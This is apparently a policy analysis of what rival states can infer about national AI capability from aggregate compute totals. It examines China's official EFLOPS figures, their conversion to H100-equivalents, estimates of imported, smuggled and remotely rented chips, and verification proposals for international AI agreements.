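# What rivals can infer about national AI capability from aggregate compute totals

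## Background: national compute totals and the agreements that would use them

A national compute total is a single figure for all the AI hardware a country holds, or all the computation it uses to train AI models, in a stated period. China already publishes totals of roughly this kind. Several proposals for international agreements on AI would have states declare related quantities to each other or to an international body. Even if a declaration is meant to reassure a rival, the rival's analysts can use it to estimate how capable the country's best models are, when stronger ones will arrive, and how much of the hardware serves the armed forces. The official who signs the declaration has to judge beforehand how much those analysts will be able to infer.

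### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Many AI chips descend from graphics processing units, and people in the field still call them GPUs. Analysts commonly compare hardware with the H100, a chip made by the US company Nvidia, and express amounts in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the amount of hardware whose peak arithmetic rate equals that of one H100.

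The model behind a chatbot is a file of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. Chips run text or other data through the model, measure how wrong its predictions are, adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Running the finished model for a task, such as answering a question or writing a program, is called inference.

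Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, while a single cluster of only a few GPUs can run a copy of it afterwards. But a company with hundreds of millions of users runs a great many copies, so inference can occupy a large part of a country's chips. Most of those chips could do training instead, so a chip count doesn't show how a country divides them between training and inference. The distinction may also matter less than it used to, because developers now get better answers from a finished model by letting it run longer, and training figures don't include that computation.

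### Why computation is the thing to count

The quality of a model depends on the computation, data, and algorithms used to build it. Data, algorithms, and finished models are all information, which anyone can copy and hide. The weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, and Barnett considers it an unsolved problem to prove to another state that every copy of a model is gone.

Chips are easier to keep track of because they are expensive and specialised, and frontier development takes thousands of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason states could verify limits on training at all. Barnett also notes that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that these factories rely on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory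 and for the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Barnett thinks it would be considerably easier to track new chips as they leave those factories than to find the ones already sold.

Computation is an imperfect measure of capability because better algorithms reduce the amount needed to reach a given level. The estimates Barnett collects range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction per year, which compounds to between 9-fold and 3,600-fold over two years. An analyst who knew exactly how much computation a country had used for training would still be quite unsure how capable its models were.

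### Stock, rate and quantity

"Compute" can refer to different measures, and official figures do not always make clear which one they report. FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations performed, while FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware can perform them. One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second.

| Measure | Unit | Illustration | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of hardware | chips or H100e | 10,000 H100e | whether the chips are running, and whether they sit close enough together to share a job |
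| Rate | FLOP/s or EFLOPS, with the number format | 10 EFLOPS at FP16 | how long the hardware works, and how efficiently |
| Quantity of computation | FLOP | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | whether one model received it or fifty |

The illustration takes a round 10^15 FLOP/s as the peak rate of an H100 in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Ten thousand such chips have a combined peak of 10^19 FLOP/s, or 10 EFLOPS. To get from there to a quantity one needs a duration and a training utilisation, the share of the peak rate that a training run actually achieves. Both are assumptions here, 100 days and 40 per cent:

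10,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

If a state declares only the figure in the first or second row, its rival has to guess these last two inputs. A figure in EFLOPS also has no definite meaning without a stated number format, because the same chip performs more operations per second on shorter numbers.

### What the proposals would have states declare

The most demanding scheme is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs. Runs above 10^24 FLOP are forbidden, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. The upper limit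 is low enough that it would have forbidden two existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would allow no cluster larger than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A little arithmetic connects this rule with the thresholds. At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed above, 16 H100s need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. The owner of one small unmonitored cluster could slip past the lower line but would have trouble with the upper one. (Barnett worries about owners who link many small clusters over a network, which would defeat the rule.)

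Governments would find the existing chips by combining mandatory reporting with supply-chain records, power consumption data, whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and their own intelligence services. The draft explicitly supports separate American and Chinese efforts to check each state's report. Besides the total, the other side would learn which facilities hold chips and, through inspectors with continuing physical access, something about what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information as a drawback of their plan, but accept it.

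Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from July of that year with several authors at the US research organisation RAND, start from use. They leave open which rules states might adopt and ask how anyone could verify them. Their subject is large-scale computation, by which they mean thousands of AI chips working for several months. A state or company would declare what it did with that computation: which models it trained, on which data, with which code. Verifiers would then have to establish that

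- the declared models and outputs really came about as described;
- the models, data and code have the properties that the rules require;
- the declared uses account for all the work done in known data centres;
- nobody is hiding further data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

The third item involves a compute total. Sensors such as power meters could give an estimate of how much computing a data centre did, and the declared jobs should add up to it. The fourth item depends on some record of who owns which chips, since otherwise nobody could tell which data centres were missing. Baker and colleagues want the declarations to pass through technologies that preserve confidentiality, but they mainly want to protect models, data and code, which a rival could steal. How sensitive a plain count of chips would be is a separate question. Baker and colleagues also expect states to be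 able to get around checks built into or attached to the chips until much more research is done. Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews need less preparation. Checking an early declaration would therefore depend mostly on people and intelligence work, and the receiving state would have good reason to compare the declaration with its own estimate.

Barnett, also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks for much less in *The Closing Window* (August 2026). Developers would have to report their capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles to their own government. Barnett also recommends reciprocal sharing between governments, with the locations of major AI data centres and updates on internal AI capabilities as the two examples. Neither example is a compute total, though a list of major sites would help an analyst considerably in estimating one.

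For Barnett, the aim of sharing compute totals is partly to build trust for a later agreement and partly to let each state assess whether its rival is getting close to catastrophically dangerous systems. The second aim requires rivals to infer something about each other's capability, which a defence ministry would see as a risk. Sharing cannot achieve that aim without some of this risk, because a total that revealed nothing about dangerous capability would not reassure the rival.

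### Where US–China diplomacy stands

The agreements between Washington and Beijing so far are much more limited than those that would use national compute totals. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, inside their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear at the time which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would notify the other about. In any case, an incident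 alert carries no information about how many chips a country has.

Before the November round, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described an agenda of shared testing methods and a direct alert channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for the technology to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said they had reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained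 how this will work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

The reported outcomes of September and November include no declaration of chips or training computation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

Chips did come up during Shenzhen week, as an object of competition. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. A count of the chips on Chinese soil leaves out this remote compute, meaning hardware abroad that a country's firms use over a network, even though a Chinese company can train a model on it. The controls also add a reason for secrecy that has little to do with AI safety, because Washington could use any honest Chinese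 total to judge how well its export restrictions are working.

### From a reported figure to an estimate of capability

An analyst might receive a declaration, or might have only a total that the country published for its own reasons. In either case, the analyst then works through six quantities.

1. The reported figure. The analyst has to find out what the country counted, in which unit, and on what date.
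2. The chip stock. This means converting the figure into H100e and comparing the result with what trade, production and smuggling data suggest.
3. The largest training run. Only some of the chips can work on a single job, for a limited time and below their peak rate. Remote compute may add to them.
4. Model capability. A scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier models, predicts a model's error from the computation, data and parameters used to train it. The analyst must then correct for better algorithms and translate a predicted error into things a model can do.
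5. The timeline. Two or more totals from different dates give a growth rate, from which the analyst projects when a larger run becomes possible.
6. The military share. Nothing in the timeline helps here. The analyst goes back to the chip stock, subtracts every civilian use that is known, and examines the residual.

Errors in the inputs multiply. If, for illustration, the analyst could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction on each of three inputs (the conversion to H100e, the share of chips available to one run, and training utilisation), the estimate of the largest run could be eight times too high or eight times too low. That is a 64-fold range, even before applying a scaling law. Independent errors are rarely all in the same direction, so the likely range is narrower, but it is still wide compared with the factor of four or five between the 2025 models above and the limit in the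 draft agreement.

Barnett warns that states may keep large quantities of AI chips in sensitive military data centres and refuse to let anyone track them. If a country leaves those chips out of its total, an analyst who estimates the military share by subtraction will miss them.

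## Reading the total: units, scope and date

The Chinese government calls its national total "intelligent computing capacity" and reports it in EFLOPS or in PFLOPS, which are a thousand times smaller. At the end of June 2026 the total was 2,185 EFLOPS. Officials have been fairly clear about the number format behind the total but much less clear about which machines they counted.

### Two official series under one name

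China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees telecommunications, publishes one series of totals for intelligent computing power. Vice-minister Xiong Jijun gave a total of 788 EFLOPS for the end of June 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025). The total had reached 1,882 EFLOPS by the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and 2,185 EFLOPS by the end of June. Zhou and Zhao (2026) report the latest figure, 2,592 EFLOPS for the end of September, in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*.

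The National Data Administration (NDA), the government's data policy agency, publishes the other. Its annual report put the total at 1.59 million PFLOPS, or 1,590 EFLOPS, at the end of 2025, according to *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026).

Both bodies use FP16. Gao gives that format for the NDA's figure, and Xinhua (2026) gives it for the ministry's June 2026 total. Reports of the ministry's earlier figures mention no format. But the ministry says its total rose 177 per cent in the year to June 2026, which matches a rise from 788 to 2,183. Since the ministry treats these two figures as comparable, the older one is almost certainly in FP16 as well.

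In August 2025 the two bodies' totals roughly agreed. The NDA's head, Liu Liehong, put the total at 780,000 PFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). The totals have since diverged. Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, gave 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) for the end of June 2026, 50.9 per cent more than at the end of 2025, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). That growth rate fits the NDA's end-2025 figure of 1,590 EFLOPS, so his number evidently belongs to the NDA's series. His number is 215 EFLOPS higher than the ministry's total for the same day, and the officials gave no reason for the difference.

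An analyst should therefore avoid joining the two series. China's capacity appears to grow by 37 per cent in six months if the NDA's December figure is compared with the ministry's June figure, but the NDA's own figures show growth of 51 per cent.

Other figures for "intelligent computing" are even less comparable. The market-research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur estimated China's total at 725.3 EFLOPS in 2024 and forecast 1,037.3 for 2025, as the journalist Gu reported. An official plan from 2023, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, aimed for more than 300 EFLOPS of computing of all kinds by 2025, with 35 per cent of it intelligent, or about 105 EFLOPS. The ministry's figure for mid-2025 was over seven times that. Chinese firms may have built far more than the planners expected, but a change of number format could also produce a jump of this size, even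 if no chips were added.

### Converting EFLOPS into H100-equivalents

To convert the total, the analyst divides it by the peak rate of one H100 in the same format. Lockwood, who writes on high-performance computing, derives that rate from the chip's design. An H100 has 528 tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices. Each performs 1,024 operations per clock cycle, and the chip runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second:

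528 × 1,024 × 1.83 × 10^9 ≈ 0.989 × 10^15 FLOP/s

This is 0.989 PFLOPS, slightly less than the round number in the earlier illustration. Lockwood works it out for BF16, another 16-bit format, which the H100 processes at the same speed as FP16. For June 2026 the division is then:

2,185 × 10^18 ÷ (0.989 × 10^15) ≈ 2.2 million H100e

Officials have not said whether their total uses "dense" or "sparse" ratings. The dense rating assumes that the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises a sparse rating twice as high, which assumes that two out of every four values are zero and that the chip skips them. Lockwood points out that the chip does no more arithmetic in this mode, because multiplying by zero needs none. Developers seldom train large models this way, so the dense rating is the sensible basis for comparison. But a data centre operator filling in a form might well report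 the higher advertised rating.

| Date | Source of figure | Total (EFLOPS) | H100e if ratings are dense | H100e if all ratings are sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | MIIT | 788 | 0.80 million | 0.40 million |
| December 2025 | NDA | 1,590 | 1.61 million | 0.80 million |
| March 2026 | MIIT | 1,882 | 1.90 million | 0.95 million |
| June 2026 | MIIT | 2,185 | 2.21 million | 1.10 million |
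| June 2026 | National Institute of Data Development | 2,400 | 2.43 million | 1.21 million |
| September 2026 | MIIT | 2,592 | 2.62 million | 1.31 million |

The last column is an extreme case because it assumes every operator used a sparse rating for every chip. If sparse ratings made up half of the June 2026 total, for example, the ministry's figure would be about 1.7 million H100e. The official numbers for that month are consistent with any figure between 1.1 and 2.4 million.

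Clock speed is a smaller source of error. A chip's peak rate depends on how fast one assumes it runs, and owners who submit machines to the supercomputer rankings calculate the peak themselves, using different conventions. Lockwood reports that for the A100, the H100's predecessor, Nvidia assumed 1,305 MHz and the manufacturer HPE assumed 1,095 MHz. The chip can reach 1,410 MHz, which gives a peak rate 29 per cent higher than HPE's assumption does.

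Even a perfect conversion to H100-equivalents (H100e) would measure only peak arithmetic speed. Weaker chips totaling two million H100e can be much less useful for one large training run than two million H100s, because memory and connections between chips also matter.

### The "6,000 times" comparison

A total can mislead badly when people compare it with the wrong thing, as happened with the March 2026 figure. *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, a South China Morning Post article carried by The Star, compared the ministry's 1,882 EFLOPS with China's computing power in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The ministry's figure was more than 6,000 times higher, which implies that China's machines in the ranking total only about 0.3 EFLOPS. The article raised the possibility of a "dark pool" of hidden computing power.

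Part of the gap comes from the number format. The Top500 benchmark uses FP64, which stores each number in 64 bits. Scientific simulation needs that precision and AI mostly doesn't, so designers of AI chips devote far more of the hardware to numbers stored in fewer bits. The article stated that the two figures are not directly comparable and estimated that 1,882 EFLOPS would be 120 to 230 EFLOPS under the Top500's standard. The format therefore accounts for a factor of roughly 8 to 16.

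The ministry's total is still 380 to 730 times higher, probably mostly because it covers more computing. The Top500 lists individual machines whose owners chose to run the benchmark and submit the result. A company that rents out AI chips has little reason to do either. China's scientific centres have also withdrawn. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the ranking, told the newspaper in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines amid geopolitical tension and US export controls. China therefore probably has fast supercomputers that are missing from the list, but the 1,882 EFLOPS figure is not evidence of them, because the ministry announced it at a press conference and was counting something much broader.

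A similar mistake could do serious damage under an agreement. If a state declares every AI chip on its territory and its rival's analysts compare that count with a list of known large clusters, the difference will look like concealment. The United States also publishes no single national figure, because private companies own most of the hardware and measure it in different ways, as The Star's article notes. It would have to create one before the two countries could compare totals.

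### Where the numbers come from

The ministry says it monitors computing facilities through a system built on its China Computing Power Platform, which draws on regional platforms. In August 2025, Huanqiu reported that ten provinces, regions and municipalities had connected their platforms. A year later, the ministry announced that it had achieved integrated monitoring nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

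Some of the growth in between may therefore come from better counting. The ministry's total for September 2026 was 146 per cent higher than a year before, which implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025. The total grew by 79 per cent in the six months to March 2026 and by 38 per cent in the six months after that. The faster growth over the winter could have come from Chinese firms installing more chips or from newly connected provinces, and an outsider cannot separate the two from the totals alone.

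The NDA has been more open about how much it can observe. *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (Gao and Xiang, 2026) gives the NDA's total for the end of July 2026 as 2.45 million PFLOPS, of which a national monitoring platform covered 1.45 million. Data on the other 41 per cent, about a million H100e at dense ratings, must come from another source, perhaps reports by operators or local governments.

Operators supply at least some of the underlying data. The Shanghai Data Bureau's *上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026) requires suppliers who join the city's computing platform to report the type and amount of their capacity. A supplier looking for customers might exaggerate. If an agreement capped national totals, there would be an incentive to report too little, so a previously reliable industrial statistic could become less reliable once it was used as a declaration under the agreement.

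### Which machines belong in the total

Chinese usage divides computing into general, intelligent and super, according to *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. The report describes intelligent computing services as pooling GPUs, NPUs (processors designed for neural networks) and other chips. The Beijing municipal government's official glossary, *名词解释*, similarly defines an intelligent computing centre by its use of GPUs, FPGAs (reprogrammable chips) and the like. Ordinary processors (CPUs) belong mainly to the general category. Officials published the totals without listing the qualifying chips or saying how they treat military sites or hardware abroad.

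The choices they leave open push the total in different directions:

| Hardware | Effect on the total | What a treaty definition would have to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Chips abroad that the country's firms rent | lower if left out | whether a chip counts where it stands or where its user is based |
| Foreign-owned chips on the country's soil | higher if included | the same rule, applied to the host |
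| Retired chips | higher if included | what proof of destruction removes a chip |
| Chips in storage | lower if left out | whether a chip counts from import, delivery or installation |
| Military and intelligence sites | lower if left out | whether they count, and whether the state must list them separately |
| Scientific supercomputers with AI chips | lower if left out | whether the chip or the purpose of the machine decides |
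| Ordinary processors | higher if included | a list of chip types, or a minimum performance |

The state that hosts chips and the state whose companies use them need a shared rule for counting them. Suppose a Chinese company rents 50,000 chips in Malaysia. If Malaysia counts by location and China by user, both states declare the chips, and if the rules are reversed, neither does. China seems to count by location in its own totals. The NDA attributes more than 85 per cent of its July figure to eight national computing hubs and three zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply, all in China. If it does count by location, the published figure excludes the compute that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries.

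Whether a total includes retired and stored chips depends largely on whether statisticians start from data centres or from sales. CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2023) used both methods for 2022. Counting infrastructure gave 180 EFLOPS. Counting equipment, based on 20.91 million ordinary servers and 820,000 AI servers shipped over six years, gave 302 EFLOPS, which is 68 per cent more. A shipment count includes machines in offices and small server rooms that a survey of data centres could miss, but it also includes old machines until someone subtracts them. Both totals included ordinary servers, so one can't apply the 68 per cent directly to today's AI figures, but the gap shows that two reasonable methods can differ by more than most cheating would require.

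Ordinary processors now appear to add little to the total. The Beijing glossary equates one EFLOPS with about 500,000 mainstream server CPUs, but does not state a number format. If we assume that each of the 20.91 million ordinary servers in the white paper held two CPUs, they would add about 84 EFLOPS, or 4 per cent of the June 2026 total.

The same glossary helps to interpret a figure often reported with the total. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), an English-language report, put the "overall utilization rate" of computing facilities at 71.4 per cent. The Chinese report uses the term 上架率, which the glossary defines as the number of racks in use divided by the total number of racks, so a rack full of idle chips counts as used. The figure therefore doesn't measure fleet utilisation, and an analyst can't conclude from it that nearly three-quarters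 of China's AI chips were busy. It also covers computing facilities of every kind, so multiplying it by 2,185 EFLOPS gives no meaningful result.

### The date of the count

At the current rate of growth, an unclear count date can cause significant error. The ministry's total rose by 407 EFLOPS between the end of June and the end of September 2026, or about 137,000 H100e a month at dense ratings. The ministry publishes about three weeks after the date of the count, so its total is already around 100,000 H100e too low when it appears. Liu gave the NDA's count of 780,000 PFLOPS in a speech on 28 August 2025, but Xinhua's report didn't give the date of the count. The figure matches the ministry's almost exactly if it was for the end of June, but was probably well below the ministry's if it was for late August.

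A treaty could remove most of these ambiguities in a paragraph. It might define the total as the dense FP16 peak, at clock speeds fixed in an annex, of every listed chip on a state's territory on 30 June, installed or not and regardless of owner. The state would separately declare the chips its firms rent abroad. This would make declarations comparable and false ones easier to challenge. It would also help the rival's analysts, who now have to allow for a factor of two in China's figures because they don't know which ratings the operators used. An official who wants to keep that uncertainty can do so without lying, by declaring a number in EFLOPS and leaving the definition loose. The other side would then have to test the number against what it knows about chip imports and production.

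## Checking the total against trade, production and smuggling data

An analyst can estimate a country's chips without its help by adding up every chip it could have bought, made, smuggled or rented, or by estimating how much AI work its firms do and how many chips that work needs. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tried both methods on China in 2026, with a different writer for each, and both estimates came to about 2.8 million H100e. China's official total for the end of 2025 comes to only 1.6 million H100e at dense ratings. Much of the difference is compute abroad, which the official total seems to leave out.

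### Adding up the supply

For the supply count, Zakaria, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated four sources of compute separately.

| Source | Median (million H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 | sellers' revenue and chip prices |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 | indictments and press investigations |
| Domestic chips | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 | company reports and industry analysts |
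| Remote compute | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 | tenders and reports on data centres abroad |
| Total | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 | |

The low end of the range for the total is the sum of the four low ends, and the high end is the sum of the four high ends. All four estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either limit. If their errors are independent, the range is more like 2.2 to 4.0 million. But Zakaria claims to be confident only to within an order of magnitude, and none of the four ranges would cover a source of chips that everyone had overlooked.

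Legal imports are the most certain part of the total. Zakaria takes most of the numbers from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's quarterly revenue from AI hardware, splits it between chip models using what Nvidia tells investors, and divides by the price of each model. One example is the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth in spring 2025 at about $10,000 to $13,000 each, which gives 354,000 to 460,000 chips. Each H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e, so together they add 53,000 to 69,000 H100e.

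Epoch AI has since been able to test this method against Nvidia's own figures. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one, Blackwell, by October 2025. Epoch AI's model had estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Those are good outside estimates, but Nvidia's figures exclude China, so they don't directly test the Chinese numbers.

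Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the domestic item, with about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a similar total, with 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024 and 805,000 the year after. However, Zakaria's Huawei numbers come from Epoch AI, which compiles them from outside analysts, so both totals may come from the same estimate. The units also differ slightly, because Zakaria and Epoch AI define H100e by 8-bit arithmetic while the Chinese government uses FP16. The two definitions agree for any chip that, like the H100, runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in FP16, but a domestic chip with poor 8-bit support counts for less in Zakaria's total than in the official one.

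Customs statistics are a poor way to count AI chip imports, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Most international trade data use broad categories that mix AI hardware with other electronics. Even under the detailed US code for graphics processors, recorded imports are far lower than Nvidia's production would suggest, probably because the chips cross borders inside servers.

Customs data are more useful when two countries record the same trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap is some evidence of smuggling, but two countries' records often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

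Remote compute is the largest and least certain item. The biggest input is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the US company Oracle operates for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Zakaria also scales up the figure for known sites to account for undiscovered ones. The four major American cloud providers would not tell Zakaria what share of their computing serves companies based in China.

Published figures for China's share of world compute differ mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI also estimates from customs data that about 10 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China. Zakaria's 2.8 million would be a higher share, 14 per cent of a world total of 20 million, because it also includes compute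 that Chinese firms rent.

### Estimating what smugglers brought in

Smuggled chips leave traces where they exit the legal supply chain and where dealers in China sell them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes a separate estimate from each kind of evidence and combines the two.

The diversion estimate starts with a list of allegations totaling about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nine-tenths of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100e, but nobody has shown where they went.

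Epoch AI reduces the 282,000 to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up to include undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of the total, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e, but the result changes eightfold across that range.

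The estimate from resale multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Reporters that year found 70 to 100 sellers and heard of orders ranging from a few dozen chips to 2,000. After adding chips that buyers import without a dealer, Epoch AI gets a median estimate of 700,000 H100e.

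Epoch AI averages the two estimates to get 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging makes this range narrower than either of the original ranges, but it may be too narrow because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

Zakaria's median of 452,000 isn't fully independent of Epoch AI's, because both draw on an estimate for 2024 by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Zakaria and Epoch AI are fairly close on the number of chips (378,000 and 466,000) but disagree more about which chips they were. Epoch AI thinks about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100e. These estimates can also change quickly. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of the Supermicro case.

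Documents alone reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), a US group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought over about six months. It also found 50 diverted shipments in trade data, worth $13.4 million in total, about half a per cent of the sum in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

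### Working back from the workload

The second ChinaTalk writer started from what the chips do. Corvino, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, reached 2.8 million in four steps:

1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation, surveillance and other uses keep about 237,000 H100e busy with inference at any moment.
2. Chips deployed for inference are busy 55 per cent of the time, since demand falls at night and operators keep some capacity free for peaks. That means about 431,000 H100e.
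3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 per cent, each H100e provides 2,336 hours, so training needs about 128,000 H100e.
4. The sum, about 558,000 H100e, is the minimum that could do the work. Corvino assumes a fleet utilisation of 20 per cent, because many chips are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. Dividing by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

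Many of the inputs are educated guesses. Corvino estimates business use at 50,000 H100e by assuming that Chinese demand is 40 per cent of American demand. Corvino puts government surveillance, military-adjacent and industrial uses at 45,000 combined, and trusts this number least. For training, Corvino starts with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and adds 50 per cent because Chinese labs may under-report.

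None of these guesses matters as much as the last step, which multiplies everything by five.

| Assumed fleet utilisation | Origin of the percentage | Implied stock (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Corvino's low end | 5.6 |
| 20% | Corvino's central value | 2.8 |
| 30% | Corvino's high end | 1.9 |
| 36.8% | card-hours used at Chinese AI computing centres in 2025 | 1.5 |
| 71.4% | official share of racks filled, misread as utilisation | 0.8 |

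Corvino says that one percentage point changes the estimate by about 186,000 H100e, but that is an average. Raising the percentage from 10 to 11 lowers the estimate by about 500,000, while raising it from 30 to 31 lowers it by only about 60,000. The match between the two ChinaTalk totals therefore depends heavily on a percentage that Corvino took from conversations and the range others propose.

The calculation also conflicts with Corvino's definition of fleet utilisation as the share of all chips doing anything at a given moment, because the 558,000 already includes idle chips. About 271,000 H100e are in use, with 237,000 running inference and 34,000 training if the 298 million training hours are spread over the whole year. Dividing 271,000 by 20 per cent gives about 1.4 million, half the published 2.8 million. A stock of 2.8 million would mean that only about 10 per cent of China's chips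 are busy at any moment.

The official 71.4 per cent in the last row is the share of racks filled, which can be much higher than the share of chips in use. Guo (2026) reports in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* that China's large AI computing centres generally fill over 70 per cent of their racks but use only 25 to 40 per cent of their server capacity.

The 36.8 per cent figure is closer to what the analyst needs. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) attributes it to CAICT, the state research institute, which counted 3.8 billion card-hours supplied in 2025 and 1.4 billion used. A card-hour is one chip available for one hour, so 434,000 chips would supply 3.8 billion card-hours in a year. Zakaria's legal and domestic items contain about 4.4 million chips. Even if half of those arrived too late in the year to count, the CAICT figure covers only about a fifth of the rest, and the chips it covers are probably not typical.

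CAICT found in November 2025 that use varied widely between computing centres, especially those built by local governments. Alibaba's chief executive says that almost no card in the company's servers is idle, while Huxiu says that more than half of China's 500-odd AI computing centres stand empty. According to Guo, centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips have more customers than they can serve, and most of those with lesser brands are idle. Average use across the country could therefore be low even if the leading AI companies were short of chips.

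### Subtracting the known chips

Suppose China declared the NDA's end-2025 total of 1,590 EFLOPS under an agreement. A rival interested in smuggling would convert it to H100e at dense ratings, leave remote compute aside, and subtract Zakaria's figures for legal imports and domestic chips:

1,608,000 − 463,000 − 904,000 = 241,000 H100e

This residual is an unreliable measure of the smuggled stock. It is only 15 per cent of the declared total, so fairly small errors elsewhere can double it or erase it. It is about half of Zakaria's median for smuggling and slightly below the bottom of Epoch AI's range, but that does not show that both estimates are too high.

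| Change to the calculation | Residual (H100e) |
|---|---|
| None | 241,000 |
| Domestic chips at the low end of Zakaria's range | 585,000 |
| Domestic chips at the high end | 45,000 |
| Legal imports and domestic chips both at the high end | −62,000 |
| A quarter of the Ascend 910Cs still waiting for installation (assumed) | 366,000 |
| Sparse ratings for 30% of the declared capacity (assumed) | about 0 |
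| Sparse ratings for all of it | −563,000 |

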